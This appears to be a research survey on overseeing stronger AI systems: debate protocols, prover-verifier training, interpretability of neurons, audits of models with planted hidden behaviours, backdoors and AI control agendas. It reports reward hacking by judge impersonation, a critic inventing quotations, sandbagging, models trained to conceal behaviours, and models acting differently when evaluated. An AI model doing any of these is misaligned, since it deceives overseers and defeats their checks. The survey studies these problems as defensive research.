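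| Judge | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People | Single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

People who read a debate improved their accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but they started below chance, at 41%. Their accuracy would have risen to 50% even if the debate had merely confused them into guessing, so just over half of the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that they followed the arguments. They finished only eight points above chance, after debates in which the debaters had no hidden passage to quote from.

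Irving and colleagues suggested combining several judges to reduce such bias. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 46% to 65%, but no method of combining model judges helped significantly. When similar judges discussed a debate among themselves, judges in a correct minority abandoned the right answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority adopted it. The pattern reversed in more diverse groups. True answers may therefore have less of a persuasive advantage than the theory of debate requires, at least when judges share the same biases.

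### Training models to give checkable answers

A weak judge's accuracy also depends on how clearly the stronger model writes. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions became harder to read. People with 45 seconds to check each solution made more mistakes than with the original model's solutions.

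Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model as a prover against a much smaller verifier. They rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when its role was "helpful" and with incorrect ones when its role was "sneaky". After each round, they trained a new verifier on a mixture that included solutions from earlier rounds. By the end, people could check the helpful solutions as well as they could check the original model's, and more of the helpful solutions were correct. But the prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap known as the legibility tax.

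This is an experimental version of completeness and soundness, though the researchers could test soundness only against the attacks they tried. Verifiers trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained exploitable until the fourth round. After the first round, no attack succeeded within the time allowed against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Verifiers with only a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and verifiers as large as the prover did not become more robust.

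The method also requires problems with known answers, which developers lack for many of the tasks that most need oversight. It does not test obfuscated arguments either, because it was still possible to locate the false step in a typical wrong solution. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, but GPT-4 still rated at least one part of such a solution as clearly bad.

Critic models have since become part of training language models in mathematics. Li and colleagues cite large-scale work by Shao and colleagues in 2025, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the critique.

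### Debate as a training signal

Debate is meant to be used in training, so the more direct test is whether a model trained on a judge's verdicts gives more accurate answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not see the reference answers and did not change during training.

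Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, Bob, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, and the improvement lasted for much of the training. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

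Debate made the solutions more accurate, but it did not make Bob honest. In early tests without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words, which also limited how well Bob could explain a real mistake. Even when they told Bob to confirm correct solutions, he learned to attack them because the reward favoured attacks. Against a deliberately weakened judge, he invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem.

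In the theorem, such bluffs fail because the honest side always has a reply that the judge recognises as correct. Training can work even if some bluffs succeed, as long as correct solutions survive criticism more often than wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate even as the critic increasingly misled the judge.

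They also tested whether a debater who knows the truth can convince the judge. Bob learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when they trained him to do that, but he improved only slowly when they instead rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too stubborn or inconsistent, which would mean that a debater can find a flaw and still fail to get the judge to recognise it.

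The theory predicts that longer debates let a weak judge handle harder questions. There is some support for this, since allowing the solver a rebuttal helped the weakened judge, though not the normal one. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no measurable difference, but did not train their debaters.

In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould and colleagues (2026) approximated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made solutions more accurate on programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Selecting the strongest critiques gave no clear further benefit, although the theorem depends on Bob finding the best reply. Adding a rebuttal helped with programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs. The main experiments covered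 only 28 questions, so they could have missed a small benefit from stronger critics.

None of these training experiments had the debaters repeatedly narrow a large claim down to a small one, which debate needs in order to decide every problem in PSPACE.

### A direct test of prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used prover-estimator debate to train models to split claims repeatedly into subclaims, with Alice as the prover and Bob as the estimator. The claims were answers to QuALITY questions, and larger models acted as the oracle that judged the final subclaims.

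Training had little effect. Bob's estimates did not improve consistently, and his accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice barely changed from her starting model. In a sample debate, her subclaims were mostly unrelated to the original claim, and Bob rated nearly all of them about 50% likely, even though he could read the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that training can fail to find a good strategy that exists in theory. The proof guarantees only that a good strategy exists for Bob. But the models in their experiment had only one to eight billion parameters and struggled to write coherent subclaims, so the experiment cannot distinguish this problem from a lack of ability. Guan and Hou also trained Bob to match the oracle's answers directly, whereas in the theoretical game he loses whatever Alice gains.

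They do not think their results refute the protocol. Their debates were shallow and included no arguments designed to hide a flaw, so the results could not show whether the protocol stops obfuscation. The evidence that obfuscated arguments can defeat an honest debater still comes mainly from the physics debates between people.

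## Whether trained networks resemble the hard cases

A hardness theorem guarantees that every efficient method fails on some instances. How likely a developer is to encounter such an instance depends on whether an adversary or gradient descent produced it, what distribution it comes from, how large it is, and whether an approximate answer is enough.

| | Who picks the instance? | From what distribution? | At what size is it hard? | Would an approximate answer do? |
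|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | In the proof, someone who encodes a formula; in practice, training | None: the theorem covers all networks | Solvers handle some image classifiers with 138 million parameters, but no full language model | Yes for an average failure rate, no for a guarantee about every input |
| Explanation | The same | None | Exhaustive search works for about 20 features or neurons | Often, since any short, true reason is useful, but someone must check that it is true |
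| Backdoors | A dishonest trainer | Close to that of an honest trainer's models | The 2026 guarantee is empty for 784 inputs and strong for 10,000 | Sometimes, since a user may disarm a backdoor without finding it |
| Debate | A dishonest debater | None, or random questions, depending on the protocol | Three levels of 99 subclaims, all needed, take about a million checks | Sometimes: "98% of the passages are fine" is easier to check than "all are" |

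The case for optimism is strongest for verification and explanation, because normally nobody is trying to make the network hard to analyse. It is weaker for backdoors and debate, where the adversary in the theorems is the party the overseer is worried about.

### What gradient descent has trouble learning

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic structure by accident. The standard argument concerns parities. Suppose each input x consists of n random bits, and S is a secret set of positions. The label χ(x) is +1 if x has an even number of ones in those positions, and −1 otherwise. The network has to learn which of the 2ⁿ possible sets is S, using only labelled examples.

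Gradient descent changes each weight according to how the average error depends on it. If the error is the squared difference between output and label, the only part of this gradient that depends on S is

−2 × the average of g(x)·χ(x),

where g(x) is how fast the network's output changes with the weight. Training therefore learns about S only through the correlation between g and the label.

The parities of two different sets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. If g lies between −1 and 1, its squared correlations with all 2ⁿ parities therefore add up to at most 1, so on average they are at most 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 200, a typical correlation is no larger than 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. An average over a trillion examples has a random error of about one in a million, which hides a signal that small, so the gradient looks the same whatever S is.

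Michael Kearns's 1993 statistical query model extends this to other learning methods. The learner never sees individual examples. It can query the average of any bounded function of an input and its label, and the answer is correct to within some tolerance τ. Fewer than 1/τ² parities can have a correlation above τ with any one query, so an answer of "no correlation" rules out only that many. With n = 200 and a tolerance of one in a million, the learner needs about 10⁴⁸ queries. Gradient descent on large batches fits this model because each gradient is an average.

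The argument has limits. If S contains only three of the 200 positions, there are about 1.3 million possible sets, and training can often find the right one. Ordinary algebra can recover S of any size from slightly more than 200 examples, because each example gives one linear equation. In 2020 Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that gradient descent can imitate any efficient learning algorithm if it starts from a specially designed network and processes examples one at a time. Training is also easier if the data show the running parity after each position, because the network then only has to learn whether each bit changes it.

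The obstacle is more general for pseudorandom functions, which have a secret key and produce outputs that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. If an efficient training method produced a network that predicted new outputs better than chance, running the method and checking the network's predictions would be such a test. So no efficient method, with or without gradients, can learn a pseudorandom function from examples. Bogdanov and colleagues also give a practical reason to expect cryptography to be rare in networks. Nearly all cryptographic schemes use exact arithmetic in finite algebraic structures, which is hard to express in any model that can learn from noisy data.

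A signature check is therefore unlikely to appear in a network unless someone puts it there. But a network can be hard to analyse even if it contains no cryptography. The small vision transformers in the verification competition were produced by training, and the best verifier failed on more than a third of the problems involving them.

### How readable individual neurons are

More direct evidence comes from looking inside trained networks. A transformer contains small networks that process each token separately, and their hidden units are called neurons. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Researchers usually explained this by superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. They therefore often trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to re-express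 the network's activity as a larger set of features with only a few active at a time, and studied those features instead of the neurons.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this detour is mostly unnecessary. Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

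Cammarata thinks much of the apparent confusion comes from how neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which contains neither string. The 90% figure is rough because it depends on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of many small "expert" networks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, or prediction error, by only 2.9%. AI agents also experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. From a description alone, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with random text as the comparison. The descriptions were most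 precise for strong activations, and some neurons were polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model seems to have two unrelated jobs when judged by its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases. It adds "John" when the text asks who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

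The 1% and 90% figures measure different things. A neuron that added one concept in legal texts and an unrelated one in recipes would never add both at once, but it would still serve two functions. There is also support from outside these two companies' recent work. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do.

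A large model can be hard to explain even if its neurons are readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. If 2–4% of those 286,000 neurons were not understood, roughly 6,000 to 11,000 would be unexplained on a single token. inneratom-ai had not yet tested the 90% claim.

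The connections between parts may also be hard to read. Turner, Wu and Batson explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) that even with a perfect set of features, large weights could join features that never occur together in real text. This would make the network appear to have a function that it doesn't have.

For oversight, the most important question is which texts the findings cover. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what documents Goodfire used and proposes further tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. Averages can hide rare failures. If removing weak activations multiplied the loss by 100 on one prompt in 10,000 and changed nothing else, the average loss would rise by only about 1%. The neuron studies are good evidence that ordinary training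 does not scramble a network the way program obfuscation would, but a verifier needs conclusions that hold for every input, and these studies don't provide them.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers can also test auditing directly by planting a behaviour in a model and asking an auditor who doesn't know what it is to find it. In the largest such test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They then used two methods of training the models not to confess, which made 56 models.

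The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and set its system prompt, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | What it reads or changes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Text | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many text fragments for the target to continue | Text | 58.0% |
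| A second model sets up many conversations in which the target writes the user's side | Text | 53.2% |
| A second model writes many openings for the target's answers | Text | 51.6% |
| Results of a standard set of test conversations | Text | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | Internal activations | 22.3% |

Access to the model's internals helped less than access to varied text. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on average, though on one model that was sceptical of AI regulation they raised the number of successful audits from one to eight out of 16. The models that were hardest to audit had learned their behaviour from conversations and been penalised in training for confessing. Audits of these models succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

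Sheshadri and colleagues found several reasons for the failures. When the agent had to write its own text fragments, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of its audits. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. In one case, a sparse autoencoder revealed features about competitive programming in a model that cheated on impossible coding problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

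Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, likewise found text-based methods more effective than methods that read the model's activations, though both helped. They trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective methods started the model's reply with words like "My secret is" and let the model continue.

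Human auditors have had mixed results. In an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. But *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that auditors did worse than chance at detecting sandbagging, which means hiding a capability during an evaluation. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and gave the other three odd habits to mislead the auditors. The auditors had 160 person-hours and access to the models' activations, and they classified one of the five correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly identified all three normal models as sandbagging. After a further 80 hours, with permission to train the models, they got two right.

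Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the evaluation restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. These findings parallel the theoretical result that some tasks allow mitigation without detection. Taylor and colleagues caution, however, that models trained to underperform may be easier to restore than models that sandbag without having been trained to.

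Kane, Jiao and colleagues also rely on training in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026). They train a small random share of a model's weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn to show it everywhere more quickly than one that doesn't. They planted five behaviours that appeared only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from matched controls, but training 5% of the weights distinguished the two models in all five pairs.

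The method also worked on a behaviour nobody had planted. An earlier search had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't, but no prompts that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, Kane and colleagues recovered 64% of the effect of full training for the false claims about code, and none for the other two behaviours. An auditor can use the method without knowing the trigger, but must already suspect the behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

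An auditor who also has the original model can look for changes in individual neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that this helps find behaviours that fine-tuning added.

None of these planted behaviours uses cryptography, and no proof shows that they are hard to find. In AuditBench, audits often failed because the agent overlooked or misread a clue, so the failures are not evidence that trained networks contain computationally hard problems. Nor do the successful audits show that auditors could find cryptographic backdoors, since some of these activate only with a valid signature, which an auditor can't produce by asking good questions. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model, so fine-tuned behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

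### When someone chooses the network

The evidence that training produces manageable networks depends on the trainer being honest. The argument about parities covers only what gradient descent can find, but a dishonest trainer can write a signature check directly into the weights. Christiano and colleagues' proof that efficiently learnable functions can be defended likewise applies only when the backdoored function belongs to the same learnable class as the original, and a trainer who edits the weights by hand can choose a function outside that class. A developer who trained a model and kept the records can therefore rely on this evidence more than a company that bought the model from someone else.

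A network can be hard to analyze even when its developer is honest. A random compressing layer, like the one Bogdanov and colleagues studied, has pairs of inputs that give nearly the same output, but nobody can find these pairs efficiently. Gradient descent is bad at learning cryptography, but that doesn't matter here because the developer never trains this layer. The proof doesn't cover most language models, because training changes all their layers.

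Gradient descent can also make a network harder to audit if the training objective rewards it. In AuditBench, ordinary fine-tuning was enough to make models better at concealing their behaviour. A developer could do the same by accident, for example by training a model on a judge's verdicts. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment without a critic, a model trained this way learned to write text that impersonated the judge. For that judge, such a model is not a typical trained network, because training has selected it for getting past the judge.

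A capable model might also adapt its behaviour to its overseer. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which leading models recognised that they were being evaluated, behaved differently as a result, and could lower their performance to match a weaker model's. A model like this could pass many audits without solving or creating any computationally hard problem. To get cryptographic protection, it would need a way to put a secret check into its weights or a program it runs, and an overseer might notice the program.

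There is little evidence on this last possibility. The sandbagging models in the audit underperformed because people had trained them to, so the experiment doesn't show how a model with its own reasons to underperform would behave. Taylor and colleagues think such a model could be easier to catch, because its reasoning might reveal its strategy, or harder, if it adapted to the auditors' methods.

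## How these arguments have changed research agendas

The best evidence of why a research agenda changed is the researchers' own account, because a theorem may appear shortly before a change without causing it. Some researchers who changed course have cited a theorem, while others have cited an experiment or the lack of any way to measure progress.

### Ranking proposals by complexity class

The debate theorem suggested a theoretical way to compare methods of supervising AI, by the complexity class each could reach with perfect play. In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger did this for a range of proposals. He treated the human supervisor as a polynomial-time algorithm and put no limit on the model's computing power. A proposal reaches a class if, for every problem in it, the supervisor can act during training so that every perfectly trained model answers correctly.

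| Proposal | Class reached |
|---|---|
| Imitation: the model copies a person | P |
| Debate | PSPACE |
| Recursive reward modelling: earlier models help a person judge the next one | PSPACE |
| Amplification: the model imitates a person who can consult copies of the model | PSPACE, later raised to exponential time |
| Market making: one model predicts what a person will come to believe, and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction | Exponential time |
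| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP |
| Amplification or market making with pointers into objects of any size | Every problem that an algorithm can decide |

These are lower bounds, so a proposal might reach further. The best earlier result for recursive reward modelling had been NP.

Readers objected that no feasible machine can solve the hardest problems in these classes, assuming that P is smaller than PSPACE. Real training would then never reach the perfect play that the ranking assumes, so an argument that a method is safe under perfect play would not cover the models that the method produces. Hubinger largely agreed and concluded that researchers need guarantees that hold short of perfect play. Polynomial time also describes human abilities poorly. People can solve small instances of NP-complete problems, such as a satisfiability puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, but they can't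 do some polynomial-time computations, such as multiplying a trillion numbers.

Another objection, from one reader, was that many of Hubinger's proofs are less convincing than the debate theorem because nobody expects the methods to work the way the proofs describe. These proofs have the person and the model simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In the debate theorem, by contrast, two players narrow a disagreement until the judge can settle it, which is also the reason to hope that debate favours honesty in practice. Hubinger regarded the simulation proofs as something like analogies that indicate how powerful each proposal is in theory.

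The entry in the last row requires pointers into a table larger than any computer could store, which shows how far such a ranking can be from practice. In 2025 Irving called a debate protocol based on the same idea "very silly", because real computers don't have unlimited memory. He still compared protocols by class, but asked which results still hold when claims depend on human judgement.

Results about complexity classes raised expectations for debate. Barnes and Christiano had taken the step from PSPACE to NEXP as a sign that people could supervise answers supported by exponentially long arguments, provided a person could understand each step. By the end of 2020 they thought this hope had been "overly optimistic".

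### Debate after obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano changed their minds because of the obfuscated arguments in their physics debates. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might take too much computing power. The new finding was that people could often create this situation in ordinary language.

Barnes and Christiano thought researchers could continue by looking either for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws or for reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without checking it step by step. Barnes and Christiano had begun to think about the second approach, and expected machine-learning experiments or theory to help more than further debates between people.

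Irving and Brown-Cohen kept working on debate. Their doubly efficient protocol prevents obfuscation by making one debater write out the entire argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) explained why this isn't enough. A model may have a short argument that it can follow, but the version a person can judge may be too long to write down. For example, if the human version needs the cube of the number of steps, 10,000 steps become a trillion. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore returned to protocols that explore only one path through a large argument, such as prover-estimator debate.

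Prover-estimator debate protects honest debaters only if their arguments are stable, so part of the original difficulty remains, now as the question of whether pieces of evidence are independent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this as a separate research problem in its *Computational Complexity Theory* agenda, because an AI could present many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from one source. AISI also expects most real arguments to have at least one unstable point. For instance, a debater might begin by restating the question in more detail, and a mistake there would invalidate the rest of the argument.

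The new formulation is still an improvement, because researchers can test how well independence holds in a particular subject. But in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Irving said there was no good solution yet to obfuscated arguments.

### Government funding for theory

UK AISI's alignment agenda of May 2025 made debate its initial focus. It cites obfuscated arguments as the reason that theory predicts debate will not converge to approximate honesty. AISI organised the work around safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Hilton, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for a model trained with debate. The developer would have to defend four claims:

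- Training has taught the model to play the debate game well.
- Playing the game well means giving correct answers.
- The model will behave similarly once it is in use.
- Being correct most of the time is enough for safety.

AISI wanted to turn the gaps in such arguments into separate problems that specialists could solve without knowing the whole case. It estimated that the existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment. Its list also included problems from ARC, such as the no-coincidence conjecture and the search for a natural class of functions that is defendable against backdoors but not learnable.

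Funding followed in July 2025, when the Alignment Project started with more than £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in this area, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. AISI wrote in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community underrated. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, specialists outside that community, in fields such as complexity theory, were only beginning to take AI seriously.

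UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants, for which more than 800 teams had applied. It put the total funding at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The projects range from mathematics to economics and cognitive science, and the announcement gives no separate figure for complexity theory. Of the three projects it describes, only one is close to the theory of interactive proofs. In it, the nonprofit LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

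AISI wrote in *Our priority research areas* that it expected to reopen applications in summer 2026. According to a later notice on the website of *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though AISI still planned other academic grants.

In June 2026, researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn, announced a new nonprofit called Resolution. It aims to raise $100–150 million at first and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Irving left AISI to help found it. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) gave family reasons for leaving, so the move is not evidence that he had lost confidence in debate or in government research.

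Resolution's founders said they work on several approaches at once because they know of none that is highly likely to succeed alone. They also argued that debate is useless if its safe equilibria exist in theory but practical training cannot reach them. Resolution therefore combines work on debate with learning theory, which studies the outcomes that training reaches.

### A demand that drew in cryptographers

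AISI's rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety influenced research outside the institute. Chen and colleagues quoted it in July 2026 as one of two reasons for their work on checking a single AI. The other was that debate's assumptions about the two models might be unrealistic. One of the researchers, Yael Tauman Kalai, is a cryptographer known for work on proofs that let a weak computer check a strong one.

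Established cryptographers had worked on related questions before; Goldwasser, for example, had been applying interactive proofs to machine learning for several years. But Chen and colleagues' paper is a clear case of specialists taking up a requirement that safety researchers had written down.

Barbara and colleagues' impossibility theorem also clearly steered research away from an unworkable approach. Chen and colleagues cited it and looked for protocols in two special cases that it does not rule out.

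### From detecting backdoors to disarming them

The 2022 proof that a trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor ended hope of an efficient test that could rule out tampering in any model by examining its weights. The same paper proposed smoothing as an alternative, and in 2024 Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues presented their mitigation methods as a response to the 2022 result.

Christiano and colleagues turned to screening individual inputs in the same year, but the theorem was a smaller part of their reason, since they were mainly interested in deceptive alignment.

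In its complexity agenda, AISI starts from the possibility that nobody can detect a backdoor before its trigger appears, and asks when defence is still possible and whether the hardness results depend on unrealistic models. Most encryption needs large circuits, so an attacker might find it harder to hide a backdoor in a model that consists of a small circuit calling on learned rules of thumb. AISI also asks whether developers could use backdoors for safety, for example to prevent a model from considering certain harmful plans.

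Researchers outside theory have kept developing detection methods, as the audits of models with planted behaviours show. This is reasonable, because the theorem rules out only a method that always works, and most hidden behaviours are not cryptographically protected.

### ARC's changes of direction

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began in 2021 by asking how to train a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. Barnes and Christiano had been unable to answer a similar question with debate. ARC wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so its researchers tested each idea by trying to imagine a model that would defeat it.

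ARC later looked for explanations of a model's behaviour that could reveal when an output looks good for the wrong reasons. In 2025, it proposed the no-coincidence conjecture, a precise version of its belief that surprising behaviour has an explanation. That year, it also adopted the goal of predicting a network's average output better than random sampling can.

It gave practical reasons for adopting this goal. ARC had been trying to estimate mathematical quantities from their structure, but had no standard for deciding when a method was good enough. Sampling provided one. The new goal was also more closely tied to the task of estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe.

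In one of the first test problems, many random planes cut a ball through its centre, one side of each plane is chosen, and the task is to estimate how much of the ball lies on the chosen side of every plane. Sampling does this by picking random points in the ball and counting how many fall in that region. ARC's method adds the planes one at a time and keeps a polynomial that approximates the region so far. It competes with sampling in accuracy and running time, and a generalised version can estimate how often a random logical formula is true. The researcher who described this work first joined ARC as an intern in 2022 and had not seen ARC make faster progress.

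Cryptography shaped one part of ARC's plan, although no theorem had refuted ARC's earlier goals. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives obfuscation as the reason for watching models during training.

ARC's original question remains open. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano explained that under the planned method, a developer would ask how likely an investigation would be to find something badly wrong. The method would never report that a model is trying to take over, but the estimate should rise sharply when the model starts trying. If the model could take over without leaving evidence an investigation could find, the estimate would stay low. To catch that case, the developer would have to ask about what actually happened rather than what people would observe. ARC has spent little time on this recently because it expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at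 all.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and considers ARC's approach the most promising backup. He gives ARC only about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, but estimates that its work could still reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent, for instance from 20% to 19.6%.

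He also thinks the plan is now specific enough that its failure would be visible. If it is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to find the structure in a network and use it to improve an estimate, and the author would regard continued failure to do so as a serious warning sign for the plan.

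### What critics say is missing

One reader of *Returning to ARC* doubted that a model's weights contain the information that matters most for alignment. Whether an action fits someone's intentions also depends on what they meant, who else it affects, and what permission the model had. The reader objected that formal work often leaves such questions to a component like a "catastrophe detector" and then proceeds as if it existed.

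ARC partly concedes this. It says little about how to build a detector that a smarter model could not fool, and *A Mike's-Eye View* calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the plan.

One commenter raised a similar objection to AISI's agenda. They didn't expect debate to work, but welcomed the agenda because solving many of its subproblems would be useful anyway. They also doubted that researchers could define systematic human error first and design protocols around it later, because every error looks systematic in a detailed enough model of a person. Irving replied that it might be enough to make the weaker assumption that people are wrong about some small, unknown share of questions. A protocol could then check whether errors on that share would change the answer and, if so, report that it is uncertain.

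Others wanted more experiments. Barnes wrote in 2025 that she was more excited about making debate work in practice than about pure theory. AISI itself had asked for a dataset to test whether obfuscated arguments arise in debates between AI models. Such tests may be premature. Irving said in the 2026 interview that models lose accuracy after only a few turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can debate for hours.
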